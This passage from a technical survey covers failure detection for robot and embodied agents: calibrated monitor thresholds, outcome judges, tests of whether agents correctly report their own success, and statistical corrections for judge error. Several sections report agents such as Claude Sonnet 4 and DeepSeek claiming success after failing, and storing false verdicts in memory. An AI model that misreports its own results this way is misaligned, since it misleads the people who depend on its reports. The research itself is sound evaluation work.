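Rolland and colleagues also found that the observed false alarm rates were lower than the permitted ones, but they measured the observed rates per step, while the permitted rate applies to whole rollouts. At a setting of 5%, the monitor flagged 0.2 to 3% of normal steps. At 99% it flagged 10 to 15%, which could affect nearly every rollout if the flagged steps were spread out. Their main results with a fixed threshold average over settings of 80 to 95%, which nominally allow alarms on most normal rollouts, so an operator who wants a rate of 5% shouldn't expect the same performance.

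*SAFE* set its thresholds with the same rollouts it had used to choose the detector's settings. Those settings may suit the successes in that data unusually well, so new successes could score higher and set off more false alarms than the limit allows.

### Calibrating on altered scenes

A developer can prepare for changed conditions by including some of them in the calibration set. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) altered familiar tasks by adding distracting objects, rewording the instruction, or both. They then reran the policy and recorded the new outcomes, because a success in the original scene might become a failure in the altered one. They used the new rollouts to retrain SAFE's detector, set its threshold, or do both.

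They tested each version under stronger changes, including new objects and different lighting. The table shows F1 scores averaged over permitted false-alarm rates from 10 to 90%:

| Policy and setting | Always "failure" | Original SAFE | New threshold only | Retrained only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_0$, simulated | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
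| $\pi_0$, real | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| $\pi_0$-FAST, real | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Most of the improvement came from retraining, and changing only the threshold added at most 4 points. With $\pi_0$ on the real robot, always answering "failure" scored higher than any version of the detector, though that would also flag every success as a failure.

The results at low false-alarm settings are more relevant to a working robot. At a permitted false-alarm rate of 10%, the full method raised the F1 score for $\pi_0$ on the real robot from 0.17 to 0.30. About 58% of those test attempts failed, so a score of 0.30 means the detector caught at most about 31% of the failures. The F1 score doesn't show whether the false-alarm rate stayed within that limit.

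Calibrating on altered scenes can make the monitor miss more failures in ordinary scenes, because the threshold rises if successes in the altered scenes have higher scores. This may be why the retrained detector's F1 score on the real robot with $\pi_0$ fell from 0.58 to 0.54 when it also got a new threshold.

When Rajaprakash and colleagues added several more kinds of alteration to the calibration set, including lighting and tabletop textures, the detector generally did worse than with distracting objects and reworded instructions alone. They acknowledge that the method doesn't restore the formal guarantee and may still fail under changes missing from the calibration set. Even if the set included the right changes, the guarantee would apply only if the robot encountered them about as often as they appear in the set.

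Calibrating on a few real rollouts may still be worthwhile when most of the training data is simulated. A detector trained in simulation, with a threshold set from altered real scenes, averaged an F1 score of 0.52 on the real robot, compared with 0.48 for one trained and calibrated entirely on the smaller real dataset.

### Adjusting the threshold during use

An adaptive threshold changes as the robot works. In a simple version, the monitor raises the threshold by $\eta(1-a)$ after each false alarm and lowers it by $\eta a$ after each success without an alarm, where $a$ is the permitted false-alarm rate and $\eta$ sets the step size. With $\eta = 0.1$ and a permitted rate of 10%, the threshold rises by 0.09 or falls by 0.01. These changes balance when one success in ten causes an alarm, so the long-run rate should settle near 10% even after conditions change. *Conformal Policy Learning for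 Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* mentions a more refined method, conformal PID control, which uses update rules from control engineering.

This feedback is hard to get on a robot. If the robot stops at every alarm, nobody finds out whether the attempt would have succeeded, so the operator has to let some flagged attempts continue or have a person judge them. The threshold also adapts slowly. If new lighting raises the scores of successful attempts by 0.9, the threshold will catch up only after at least ten false alarms. If the monitor's scores no longer separate failures from successes under the new conditions, the false-alarm rate will still return to 10%, but the monitor will catch hardly any failures.

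### Requiring early detection too

Podolinsky and colleagues built VLA-TuG, a monitor that uses the hidden states of a vision-language-action (VLA) model, and set its alarm threshold to meet two targets: a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum share of failures detected by the time they begin. They used Gemini 3.5 Flash to label when each failure began from the videos, which cost about one cent per failed attempt.

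A method called Learn-then-Test sets the threshold by trying 181 candidates on a calibration set that includes both successes and failures. For each candidate, it calculates how likely the observed results would be if the threshold's true rates missed either target, and it accepts the threshold only if that probability is very low. Among the accepted thresholds, it picks the one that detects the most failures early. If it accepts none, it abstains, so the developer knows before using the robot that the available evidence doesn't show the monitor can meet the targets.

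This test is stricter than the ordinary conformal rule. Suppose the false-alarm target is 20% and the calibration set has 80 successes. At the strictness Podolinsky and colleagues use, the method accepts a threshold only if at most 6 of the 80 cause a false alarm, while the ordinary rule would allow 15. In return, the chosen threshold has at least a 90% chance of meeting both targets on new attempts at the same tasks, whereas ordinary conformal prediction limits only the average false-alarm rate.

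They compared the two rules over 14 simulated runs, each with a different split of the data. Early detection means an alarm no later than the start of the failure:

| Rule and false-alarm target | Runs with a threshold | False alarms, seen tasks | Early detection, seen tasks | False alarms, unseen tasks | Early detection, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both targets, 10% | 0 | none | none | none | none |
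| Both targets, 15% | 7 | 5% | 39% | 10% | 27% |
| Both targets, 20% | 7 | 10% | 58% | 16% | 37% |
| Ordinary conformal, 10% | 14 | 9% | 53% | 16% | 35% |
| Ordinary conformal, 20% | 14 | 19% | 73% | 37% | 62% |
| Ordinary conformal, 30% | 14 | 29% | 83% | 57% | 77% |

With the false-alarm limit set at 20%, the stricter rule stayed within it on seen tasks in all seven runs where it accepted a threshold. The ordinary rule did so in 8 of 14 runs, but its false-alarm rate averaged 19%, which is consistent with its guarantee. On unseen tasks, where neither rule has a guarantee, the stricter rule stayed within the limit in 5 of 7 runs and the ordinary rule in 3 of 14.

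Much of this advantage comes from choosing a higher threshold. On unseen tasks, the ordinary rule with a 10% target produced almost the same rates as the stricter rule with a 20% target. A developer who expects conditions to change could therefore get a similar safety margin by setting the ordinary rule's target to half the tolerable false-alarm rate. However, the ordinary rule would never abstain when detection is poor. The comparison is also rough, because the stricter rule's averages leave out the seven runs where it abstained.

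The method often abstains when data is scarce. The simulated runs had 66 to 90 successes and 92 to 120 failures for calibration, and the method still rejected every threshold at the 10% target. The real-robot tests had too few successes for the method to certify any useful pair of targets. In such cases, a team can record more rollouts, relax a target, improve the monitor or keep a person watching.

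### Early alarms against accurate ones

A lower threshold gives earlier alarms because a rising score reaches it sooner, but it also causes more false ones. In the table, raising the ordinary rule's target from 10% to 30% increased early detection on unseen tasks from 35% to 77% and false alarms from 16% to 57%. Tightening FIPER's thresholds reduced false alarms but delayed warnings.

A better score can improve both. Podolinsky and colleagues trained VLA-TuG only on the part of each failed rollout up to the start of the failure, so that it would learn what precedes a mistake rather than what follows it. They measured average early detection at false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%, where random alarms would average about 20%. On simulated tasks that required a new skill, VLA-TuG averaged 39%, compared with 22% when they labeled every step of a failed rollout as a failure. On unseen tasks with a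 real robot, it averaged 26% and SAFE-LSTM averaged 25%.

An alarm also has to leave time for a response. Podolinsky and colleagues count an alarm as early even if it comes at the moment the failure begins. If a robot takes half a second to stop, its developer should count an alarm as early only if it comes at least half a second before the failure begins, and choose the threshold again on that basis.

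The robot can respond to some alarms by slowing down instead of stopping. Suppose slowing down wastes 3 seconds when nothing is wrong, stopping wastes 60, and either would save 19 minutes if the attempt is failing. Under the cost rule, the robot should then slow down when the probability of failure passes about 0.3% and stop when it passes 5%. Slowing down early gives the monitor time to collect more evidence before the robot commits to the 60-second stop.

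## Whether the acting model can judge its own success

A runtime monitor or outcome judge uses extra resources, adds delay and needs its own threshold. It would be simpler to let the acting model, which controls the robot, judge its own success. The acting model has the instruction, its own plan and the history of the attempt, including anything the cameras showed before the arm blocked the view.

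The main argument against letting a model judge its own success is that whatever caused a mistake may also keep the model from noticing it. A model that mistook the blue block for the red one when it reached for it will probably do so again when it checks the result. What a language-model agent has already written about its actions also influences its final report. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) describes a simulated task in which agents had to sit on a couch. Gemini 4 and DeepSeek issued the "sit" command, reported that they were seated and stopped, but neither passed the benchmark's hidden check. They seem to have treated giving the command as proof that they were seated.

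It is easy to confuse three questions: whether the model's internal state contains evidence of failure, whether the model uses that evidence in its report, and whether a separate judge would do better with the same evidence. Policies' hidden states often contain such evidence, since detectors trained on them can recognize failures even on some new tasks. But those detectors learned from labeled outcomes, so they don't show that the policy could report the failure itself.

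### Reaching the goal and reporting it

*Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether an agent's reports are accurate. Its benchmark, VIGIL, has 1,000 episodes in simulated houses, divided equally among eight types of task. In the easiest type, the agent must click on a named object, and in the hardest it must clear an obstacle first. The agent receives one first-person image per step and a text record of up to 20 earlier turns. It is not told whether its actions worked. It must end each episode with a report, such as "success," "fail" or "closed," which the benchmark compares with the simulator's actual state.

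Each model gets two scores. $W$ is the share of episodes in which the goal holds at the end, and $B$ is the share in which the goal holds and the report is also correct. A correct report of failure adds nothing to $B$. Chen and colleagues compared 20 models and analyzed ten of them in detail, including the six below. The "failures reported as success" column is calculated from their counts.

| Model | Goal reached ($W$) | Reached and correctly reported ($B$) | Failures reported as success | Successes with no report |
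|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% | 53% | 1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 46.7% | 37.8% | 31% | 15% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% | 59% | 4% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% | 8% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.2% | 24.7% | 43% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 21.1% | 87% | 6% |

Doubao and InternVL reached the goal about equally often, but their $B$ scores differ by almost 20 points. InternVL reached the goal in 399 episodes but ran out of steps without reporting in 201 of them, compared with only 17 of 404 for Doubao. In those 201 episodes, InternVL mostly kept moving around the house after the task was done.

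That doesn't make Doubao the better judge of its own work, because it also claimed success in 59% of its failures. A model that always claims success will rarely fail to report a real one. The problem is clearer with Claude Sonnet 4, whose two scores are only 4 points apart even though it reported 650 of its 748 failures as successes. InternVL made few false claims largely because it reported anything in only 28% of episodes.

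Across the ten models, 65 to 88% of false success reports came when the agent had made no measurable progress, meaning it hadn't moved closer to the target or changed anything relevant to the task. The agents may have misjudged the scene or used "success" as a default way to end the episode, but Chen and colleagues can't tell which from behavior alone.

One type of task requires little physical work. The agent starts with an object in view and has to report its state, such as whether a microwave is open or closed. Given the same image of a closed microwave, Gemini and GPT-5.4 answered "closed" and Doubao answered "open." Claude Sonnet 4 ended 73.6% of episodes in this task with the object's state visible but gave the right answer in only 45.6% of the total. That is about 62% of the episodes where the state was visible, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

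Some wrong reports result from the required format rather than poor judgment. RoboBrain2.5-4B scored zero on the same tasks because it reported only "success" or "fail," never the state of the object.

Agents that correctly reported success did so, on average, one or two steps after reaching the goal, so giving InternVL more steps would probably not fix its missing reports. The standard prompt includes a warning not to claim success just because a scene looks right. Removing that warning made little difference, changing $B$ by at most 4.8 points in any of the 20 open-weight configurations tested.

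### What action feedback repaired

An agent that keeps walking into a table may run out of steps before it can judge the result. Chen and colleagues therefore added two signals after each action, one for "too far away to interact" and one for "path blocked." Neither signal indicates whether the task is complete. The results table shows the change in percentage points, with false and missing reports as shares of all episodes. False reports include wrong answers, such as "open" for a closed door.

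| Model | Goal reached | Reached and correctly reported | False reports | No report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +13.9 | +13.0 | −9.2 | −4.6 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | +12.1 | +12.6 | −4.6 | −8.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | +8.0 | +12.1 | +4.0 | −17.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | +4.5 | +2.3 | −3.6 | +3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.7 | +0.9 | −23.0 | +8.5 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | −0.6 | +1.5 | −4.0 | +0.7 |

The feedback helped Gemini, Doubao and Qwen3.6 finish more tasks, and they reported most of the extra successes correctly. InternVL hit obstacles 7.4 times per episode instead of 11.9, but it still ended about two-thirds of its episodes without a report.

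Claude Sonnet 4's result is better than its $B$ score suggests. The score barely rose, but false reports fell from about 70% of episodes to 47%. Its episodes also grew from 6.8 to 10.8 steps on average, so it seems to have kept trying where it would previously have claimed success. The drop in false reports would help someone who acts on what the robot reports, even though few more tasks succeeded.

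VIGIL is a simulation, and it didn't include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra. It also requires agents to report, which may lead them to make false claims that an agent with a plain "stop" command wouldn't make.

### False beliefs without bad images

*From Language to Action* (Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues, 2026) largely removed misperception as an explanation. Its simulated robot, an arm on a wheeled base, didn't process images. When the agent called a "look around" tool, the simulator returned a list of nearby objects and their true locations. The tools for grabbing and placing also returned whether the action had worked.

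The agents first had to put a mug, a box and a cube on a shelf, then swap the mug and the cube. The robot could carry only one object at a time, so it had to put one in a temporary place during the swap. The starting positions never changed.

| Model | Put the objects on the shelf | Swap the mug and cube |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% of 84 | 44.4% of 81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% of 18 | 100% of 16 |
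| Qwen3 Coder | 80% of 400 | 66.2% of 320 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 100% of 311 | 75.5% of 306 |

At the end of each task, the agent reported whether it believed it had succeeded. Shaji and colleagues compared these beliefs with the simulator in confusion matrices, which count each combination of belief and outcome. DeepSeek believed it had succeeded every time, so its success rates imply this matrix:

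| | Believed success | Believed failure |
|---|---|---|
| Task succeeded | 542 | 0 |
| Task failed | 75 | 0 |

About 88% of DeepSeek's claims were true, but only because it usually succeeded. Its balanced accuracy in judging its own work was 0.50, no better than chance. The version tested was heavily compressed to run on local computers, which may have made it worse. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 Coder also claimed success after failures. Claude Sonnet 4 never failed, so its 34 trials can't show whether it would have noticed a failure, but its VIGIL results suggest that it often wouldn't.

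False beliefs also affected later tasks. Agents sometimes refused to start the swap because they believed they had already done it. They stored each attempt in a searchable memory, labeled with their own verdict, so they could later retrieve a failed attempt as an example of success. Qwen3 Coder got slightly worse at the swap as its memory grew, and Shaji and colleagues suspect that these false labels were the cause. Their results on the overall effect of memory were inconclusive, but they recommend checking each verdict externally before storing it.

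Some self-reports are much more accurate. In CodeActionBench, Lyu and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra claimed success on 54 of its 55 successful attempts and reported failure on 14 of the 17 failed attempts that ended with a claim. Its balanced accuracy on those attempts was about 0.90, though 17 failures is a small sample. The same model's self-reports were far less accurate in RUIBench, so a good record in one setup is weak evidence about another.

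### Training a policy to signal completion

Unlike language-model agents, many vision-language-action models (VLAs) can't state whether they succeeded. *ReViP* (2026) treats a policy as having declared completion when its actions stop changing much, and calls this a false completion if the goal is unmet. This declaration is an observer's interpretation, since the policy may have stopped because it is stuck.

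Developers can instead add an output for completion. *SEES* (2026) attaches a small network to a pretrained VLA and trains only that network. The network takes the features the VLA uses to produce its planned actions, and outputs the probability that the subtask is over and an estimate of progress. The training target for the probability rises from 0 to 1 over 32 frames around the moment of completion. For a demonstration of a single skill, that moment is the last recorded frame. Once the network signals completion, the robot discards the rest of the action chunk and starts the next subtask.

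The added output takes little extra computation because the policy has already computed the features. But, like other stop signals trained on successful endings, it can trigger at the end of a failed attempt.

Progress estimates have a similar weakness. *Towards Long-horizon Embodied Agents with Tool-Aligned Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) labels progress by elapsed time, so the midpoint of a recorded subtask counts as 50%. The VLA outputs a progress estimate with its actions twice a second. In one example, the estimate passes the completion threshold after a successful grasp, and the surrounding program can move on. When the gripper misses, the estimate levels off, and the program can replan.

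The estimate is useful, but the paper describes it as a stand-in based on time rather than a calibrated measure of completion. If a demonstrator hesitates before touching the cup, the model would learn that progress rises while nothing happens. *ProgressVLA* (2026), which uses estimated progress to steer a policy's actions, also assumes that demonstrations advance steadily. That assumption fails when a robot drops the cup and has to fetch it again.

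*Echo* (2026) adds two numbers to every action chunk, a stop signal and a failure signal. Together they indicate whether the task is in progress, has succeeded or has failed. The policy generates actions by gradually refining noise, and it removes noise from these two signals faster than from the actions, so the later stages of planning can use a clearer estimate of how the task is going.

### Learning the value of a situation

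A model can also learn from the outcomes of its own attempts. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in a paper named after their model $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$, describe how the robotics company Physical Intelligence trained a VLA this way. Alongside the policy, they trained a value function, a network that predicts how well an attempt will go from the current situation. It has the same design as the policy but is smaller. Every attempt gets a success or failure label, which determines the reward at each step:

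$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the last step of a success} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the last step of a failure} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

In a successful attempt, the rewards from any step onward add up to minus the number of steps left. If the attempt fails, the large $C_{\text{fail}}$ makes that sum a large negative number. The sums are then scaled to lie between −1 and 0.

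For example, if the longest attempt at folding a shirt takes 1,000 steps, a point 200 steps before a successful finish has a value of −0.2. Suppose a crumpled shirt leads to success 200 steps later half the time and to failure, valued at −1, the other half. Its average value is −0.6, the same as for a shirt that is certain to be folded in another 600 steps. The network can in principle tell these cases apart, because it predicts a probability for each of 201 ranges of value instead of one average.

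In the examples Amin and colleagues show, the value drops when the robot makes a mistake and rises as it makes progress. They used the values to label which recorded actions had improved the situation, then trained the policy with those labels. On some of the hardest tasks, the full method more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

Those results show that the values were useful for training, but they don't measure how accurately the values would identify a failed attempt. They also don't show that a policy can do without outside judgment, because the value function learned from outcome labels and people rated the attempts in the final tests. Still, the value function trained on failures as well as successes, so it may have learned to recognize a failed outcome.

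### Writing the criteria before seeing the attempt

Retraining isn't the only option. Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, changed the order in which a judge receives information. They call the method Self-Grounded Verification, and it has two steps:

1. The model receives the task and the starting image, and describes what a successful attempt should involve.
2. It then receives the whole attempt and judges it with that description in front of it.

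The model writes its criteria before seeing the attempt because a model shown the attempt first often writes reasoning to justify whatever happened. In the domino task, for instance, it might write that every domino must be standing and close enough to hit the next one. If it then noted that one domino had fallen, that would contradict a condition it had already stated.

Andrade and colleagues tested the method on about 1,300 attempts by software agents using websites and desktop programs. These are four of the 14 model settings they tried:

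| Judge | Failures caught, usual order | Failures caught, criteria first | Successes passed, usual order | Successes passed, criteria first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 65% | 96% | 92% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44% | 54% | 92% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% | 76% | 94% | 88% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 78% | 87% | 86% | 85% |

The method caught more failures in every setting, by 8 to 25 points. It also usually rejected slightly more successes, partly because the benchmark counted some careless attempts as successes, such as buying the first search result when asked for the cheapest product. GPT-5 gained less than most of the other models, so the benefit may be even smaller for newer ones.

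Other remedies helped less. On the web tasks, the usual prompt caught 47% of failures. A majority vote raised that to 48%, criteria written by people for the benchmark raised it to 53%, and removing the "partial success" option lowered it to 36%.

The evidence from robots is more limited. In a simulated task, a policy had to insert an L-shaped piece into a base and hang a wrench on it. The judge watched the attempt and could trigger a new plan. The policy completed both parts in 24% of attempts on its own, 16% with the usual judge and 32% with the criteria-first judge. The even percentages suggest 50 attempts each, in which case the criteria-first judge added only four successes over the policy alone. The test did not measure how accurately the judge detected failures.

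Andrade and colleagues found that many of the remaining errors came from misreading images, which better criteria can't fix. They also had the method used by a judge separate from the acting model. An acting model could write its criteria before its first move, but its own account of the attempt would still be in its context when it checked whether it had met them.

### A separate judge with the same evidence

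The fresh judge in RUIBench caught most of the agents' false claims from the same final images. But removing the agent's history doesn't guarantee this result. In the web tests, the agent and the judge both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge received the screenshots and actions without the agent's written reasoning. Under the usual prompt, it still marked more than half of the failed attempts as successful.

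What the judge can observe also matters. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) studied language-model agents that revise their own work, without robots. The study measured how often a verdict accepted progress that wasn't real:

| Who gave the verdict | Success not visible | Success visible |
|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| A separate judge | 0.44 | 0.00 |

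These averages come from only three runs, but they suggest that the agent accepted its own claims without checking them. The separate judge did check them, but this helped only when there was visible evidence to examine.

*Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 64 benchmarks for robots and software agents and finds only three that explicitly test whether an agent can verify its own results. It also warns that an actor and a judge can make the same errors if they share sensors, training data or an underlying model.

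## Testing a detector and combining several checks

A detector that is accurate on the attempts its developers used to build it can still be unreliable on a working robot. The test therefore has to resemble real use, and the developers should finalize the detector's settings and threshold before the test begins.

### Building the test set

The developer should start with natural failures, recorded while the policy was trying to succeed. Staged failures are still useful for cases close to the boundary between success and failure, such as a plug that stops 2 mm short, which might occur only once in hundreds of natural attempts. The developer chooses how many staged failures to include, so their results should be reported separately.

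The labels used to test a detector should come from evidence the detector doesn't have. If a person labels an insertion from the same camera view that the detector uses, both may accept a loose plug, and the test will count the detector's mistake as correct. Someone who hasn't seen the detector's output should tug on the plug instead.

Testing a runtime monitor also requires knowing when each failure began. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* uses the stages of the task to determine this. It dates the start of the failure to when the robot last drops the object, or to the time by which a set share of successful attempts had reached the stage that the failed attempt never reaches, whichever comes first.

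The split between training and test data determines what a good score means:

| Kept out of training | What a good score supports |
|---|---|
| Some attempts and their starting layouts | Use on the same tasks and robot |
| Whole tasks | Use with new instructions |
| Whole robots and camera setups | Use on another robot |
| Whole laboratories | Use in another workplace |

Splitting the data by attempt but not by starting layout can leave near-copies of the training data in the test set. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, the training and test attempts came from separate runs, but both runs used the same tasks, stored starting layouts and random seed.

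### Both error rates, with intervals

Changing a detector so that it passes fewer failures can make it reject more successes. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents in the physical world, describes a judge that passed 26.1% of failures on one pick-and-place task. Tuning its instruction on three demonstrations cut this to 0% on the same clips, but the judge then recognized only 68.8% of successes. The survey also reports that a vision-language model used in RoboTwin 2.0 passed 61 of 101 failed runs.

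Each rate needs a confidence interval. Suppose a detector catches all 30 failures in a test. If its true miss rate is $m$, the chance of this result is $(1-m)^{30}$. That chance falls to 5% when $m$ is 9.5%, so the test can't rule out a miss rate of nearly 10%. To lower that limit to 1%, the detector would have to catch about 300 failures without a miss.

This calculation assumes that the failures are independent, but thirty missed grasps caused by one badly calibrated camera are closer to one example than to thirty. Repeatedly drawing whole tasks at random from the results, then drawing attempts within those tasks, gives a better interval. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) did this when comparing two ways of running a policy. One method gained 3.6 points, with an interval of 0.4 to 7.2 when only the attempts were redrawn. Redrawing the tasks as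 well widened the interval to −1.2 to 8.4, which includes zero.

### The elapsed-time trap

Suppose successful attempts finish within 150 steps, while failed ones run to a limit of 300. A detector that outputs the current step number reaches 300 on every failure and at most 150 on any success. If attempts are ranked by their highest score, the detector's AUROC is 1.00. At step 50, however, every attempt has a score of 50, so the scores don't distinguish attempts that will fail from those that will succeed.

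Any score that tends to grow with time gets some of this advantage. A running total grows directly with time, and the highest value of a noisy signal also tends to be larger in a longer recording. Römer and colleagues had already noticed the effect in totals taken over whole rollouts.

Li and colleagues measured it on 500 simulated attempts. Successes took a median of 13 rounds of planning and failures 28. The table shows AUROC for four signals and for a simple count of the rounds:

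| Score | Whole attempt | First five rounds only |
|---|---|---|
| Number of planning rounds | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Disagreement when the instruction is reworded | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Disagreement when the image is altered | 0.96 | 0.44 |
| Disagreement when internal activations are disturbed | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Disagreement between successive plans | 1.00 | 0.63 |

The count scores 0.50 in the last column because every attempt lasted at least five rounds. The other early scores are uncertain because only 14 attempts failed. In a second set, with an extra mug in the scene, 51 of 500 attempts failed. On this set, the four signals had AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.60 after five rounds, and only the reworded instructions did detectably better than guessing.

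Three controls expose the trap:

1. Score the attempts by length alone. A detector that can't beat this baseline hasn't shown that it does more than a timer.
2. Use only an opening section that every attempt reaches.
3. At each later step, compare only the attempts still running. They have all lasted equally long, so length can't separate them.

The third control can reveal signals that appear late. By about the twelfth round, the disturbed activations and the disagreement between successive plans had AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.79, so they did contain information about failure, but much less than their whole-attempt scores suggested. They also left little time to respond. The successful attempts still running by then were unusually slow, so the result doesn't describe successes in general.

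*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* reports an AUROC of 0.972 for its best monitor, but calls this "retrospective separability" rather than prediction, mainly because of the overlap in tasks, layouts and seed. It adds that the monitor may be measuring progress through the task.

The monitor's score of 0.972 came from steps within failed attempts, so differences in length between successes and failures can't explain it, but elapsed time could still have helped. The monitor had to pick out the last 15 steps before a failure, and when the software found no specific mistake, it placed the failure at the time limit. In those attempts, a step counter would rank the steps perfectly. Running a step counter on all the same data would show how close it comes to the monitor's score.

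The monitor was also far from ready for use. Its threshold was set on attempts with unaltered images, yet it raised an average of 3.32 warnings in each of those same attempts. Some may have been justified, because OpenVLA failed 43 of 100 such attempts in the main test.

Time limits can distort thresholds and labels too. *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (2026) examines thresholds that change during an attempt. When a successful attempt ends before the time limit, developers often repeat its last score until the limit. After the longest success ends, the threshold depends only on these repeated scores, even though failures in long tasks often appear then.

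*Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) restarted simulated attempts partway through to see whether the policy could still recover. Restarts with fewer than 100 steps left succeeded 0.2% of the time, compared with 18 to 23% for those with 200 steps left. A late restart could therefore fail because it ran out of time, even if the scene was recoverable. Giving every restart the same number of steps would avoid this.

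### Correcting a measured success rate

Suppose a policy succeeds in 60% of attempts, and an outcome judge recognizes 90% of successes and 70% of failures. The judge correctly passes 54% of all attempts ($0.6 \times 0.9$) and wrongly passes another 12% ($0.4 \times 0.3$), so it reports a success rate of 66%.

To reverse the error, let $\theta$ be the true success rate, $q_1$ the share of successes the judge recognizes, and $q_0$ the share of failures it recognizes. The reported rate is

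$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

Collecting the terms in $\theta$ gives $p = (q_0+q_1-1)\theta + (1-q_0)$, and therefore

$$\theta = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

In the example, $(0.66 + 0.70 - 1)/(0.70 + 0.90 - 1) = 0.36/0.60 = 0.60$. Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from a 1978 paper on correcting disease rates for errors in a screening test.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to language models that grade text. Its example, with the same 90% and 70%, shows that such a judge reports too high a success rate when the true rate is below 75% and too low a rate when it is above 75%. The judge also understates differences in success rate. If a policy's true rate improves from 60% to 80%, the reported rate rises only from 66% to 78%.

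The judge's own error rates have to come from a calibration set, a sample of attempts that people have labeled. With $n$ judged attempts, $m_0$ labeled failures and $m_1$ labeled successes, the approximate variance of the corrected rate is

$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

With 500 judged attempts and 50 labels of each kind, the example gives 60%, plus or minus 14 points. Judging an unlimited number of attempts would narrow the margin only to 12 points, because the judge's accuracy would still be uncertain. If people labeled 100 random attempts and the team ignored the judge, the margin would be about 10 points. With a judge that was right on 95% of both successes and failures, the margin after correction would be 7 points. The correction removes bias, but when the judge is weak, using the same number of labels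 to estimate the rate directly may give a more precise result.

The divisor $q_0+q_1-1$ is twice the balanced accuracy minus one. At a balanced accuracy of 0.60, the best score on assembly in FailBench's main comparison, the divisor is 0.20, so the correction multiplies any error in the reported rate by five. At 0.50, the divisor is zero and the correction is impossible.

The judge also has to be calibrated separately for each policy. Suppose two policies both succeed 60% of the time, but the second one's failures are harder to see and the judge detects only half of them. The judge reports a 74% success rate for the second policy. Correcting that figure with the first policy's error rates gives 73%, so the second policy seems 13 points better when the two are equal. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a case with language models where a shared calibration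 ranked the better model as the worse one with high confidence.

Training can cause this kind of change in robots. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, had a simulated arm place a cube in a tray while a fixed VLM judged the final image. In one type of failure, the gripper was still holding the cube above the tray floor. As the policy learned from attempts that the simulator confirmed as successes, the results changed:

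| | Before training | During training |
|---|---|---|
| True success | 66.8% | 97.0% |
| Attempts ending with the cube still held above the floor | 15.9% | 1.8% |
| Share of those attempts that the judge passed | 31.1% | 50.0% |
| Such failures passed, as a share of all attempts | 5.0% | 0.9% |

The judge hadn't changed, but more of the remaining failures had the cube below the tray's rim, which hid the gap from a low camera. In a separate test, the judge passed 148 of 160 failures with the cube below the rim and none of 160 with the cube above it. Some of the shift came from how Guan and colleagues updated the policy, since refitting it without selecting successes also raised the judge's error rate. Still, a team that improves its policy should measure the judge again on the new failures.

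### How AutoEval checked its judge

In *AutoEval*, Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025) built robot stations that run a policy, judge the result and reset the scene with almost no human help. For each scene, they fine-tuned a VLM on about 1,000 labeled images to answer a simple question, such as whether a drawer was open. They used the VLM only if it was right on more than 95% of about 100 new images. Otherwise, they collected the images it had misjudged and trained it again.

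They then compared the whole system with evaluations run by people. Six policies each attempted five tasks, 50 times per task under each method. The average correlation between the two sets of success rates was 0.942, where 1 is perfect. A measure of ranking mistakes, weighted by the size of the gap between the misranked policies, was 0.015, where 0 is perfect.

Adding up the published results gives 408 successes out of 1,500 for AutoEval and 379 for the human evaluations, a difference of about 2 percentage points. Agreement was weaker on some tasks. For folding a cloth, AutoEval recorded 12 successes out of 50 for the policy Open $\pi_0$, while people recorded 3. As a result, the policy ranked second under AutoEval but fourth under human evaluation. In 10 of the 30 combinations of policy and task, both methods found no successes, and such clear failures are easy to agree on.

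Navasardyan and colleagues point out that this comparison tests the whole system without isolating its judge. Zhou and colleagues did examine 50 attempts by Open $\pi_0$ to put an eggplant in a sink, and found that the judge had wrongly passed three. Despite an apparent accuracy of 94%, the judge may have missed most of the failures. The policy succeeded in 47 of 50 attempts at this task in the main comparison, and if it did about as well in the examined run, there were only about three failures to catch.

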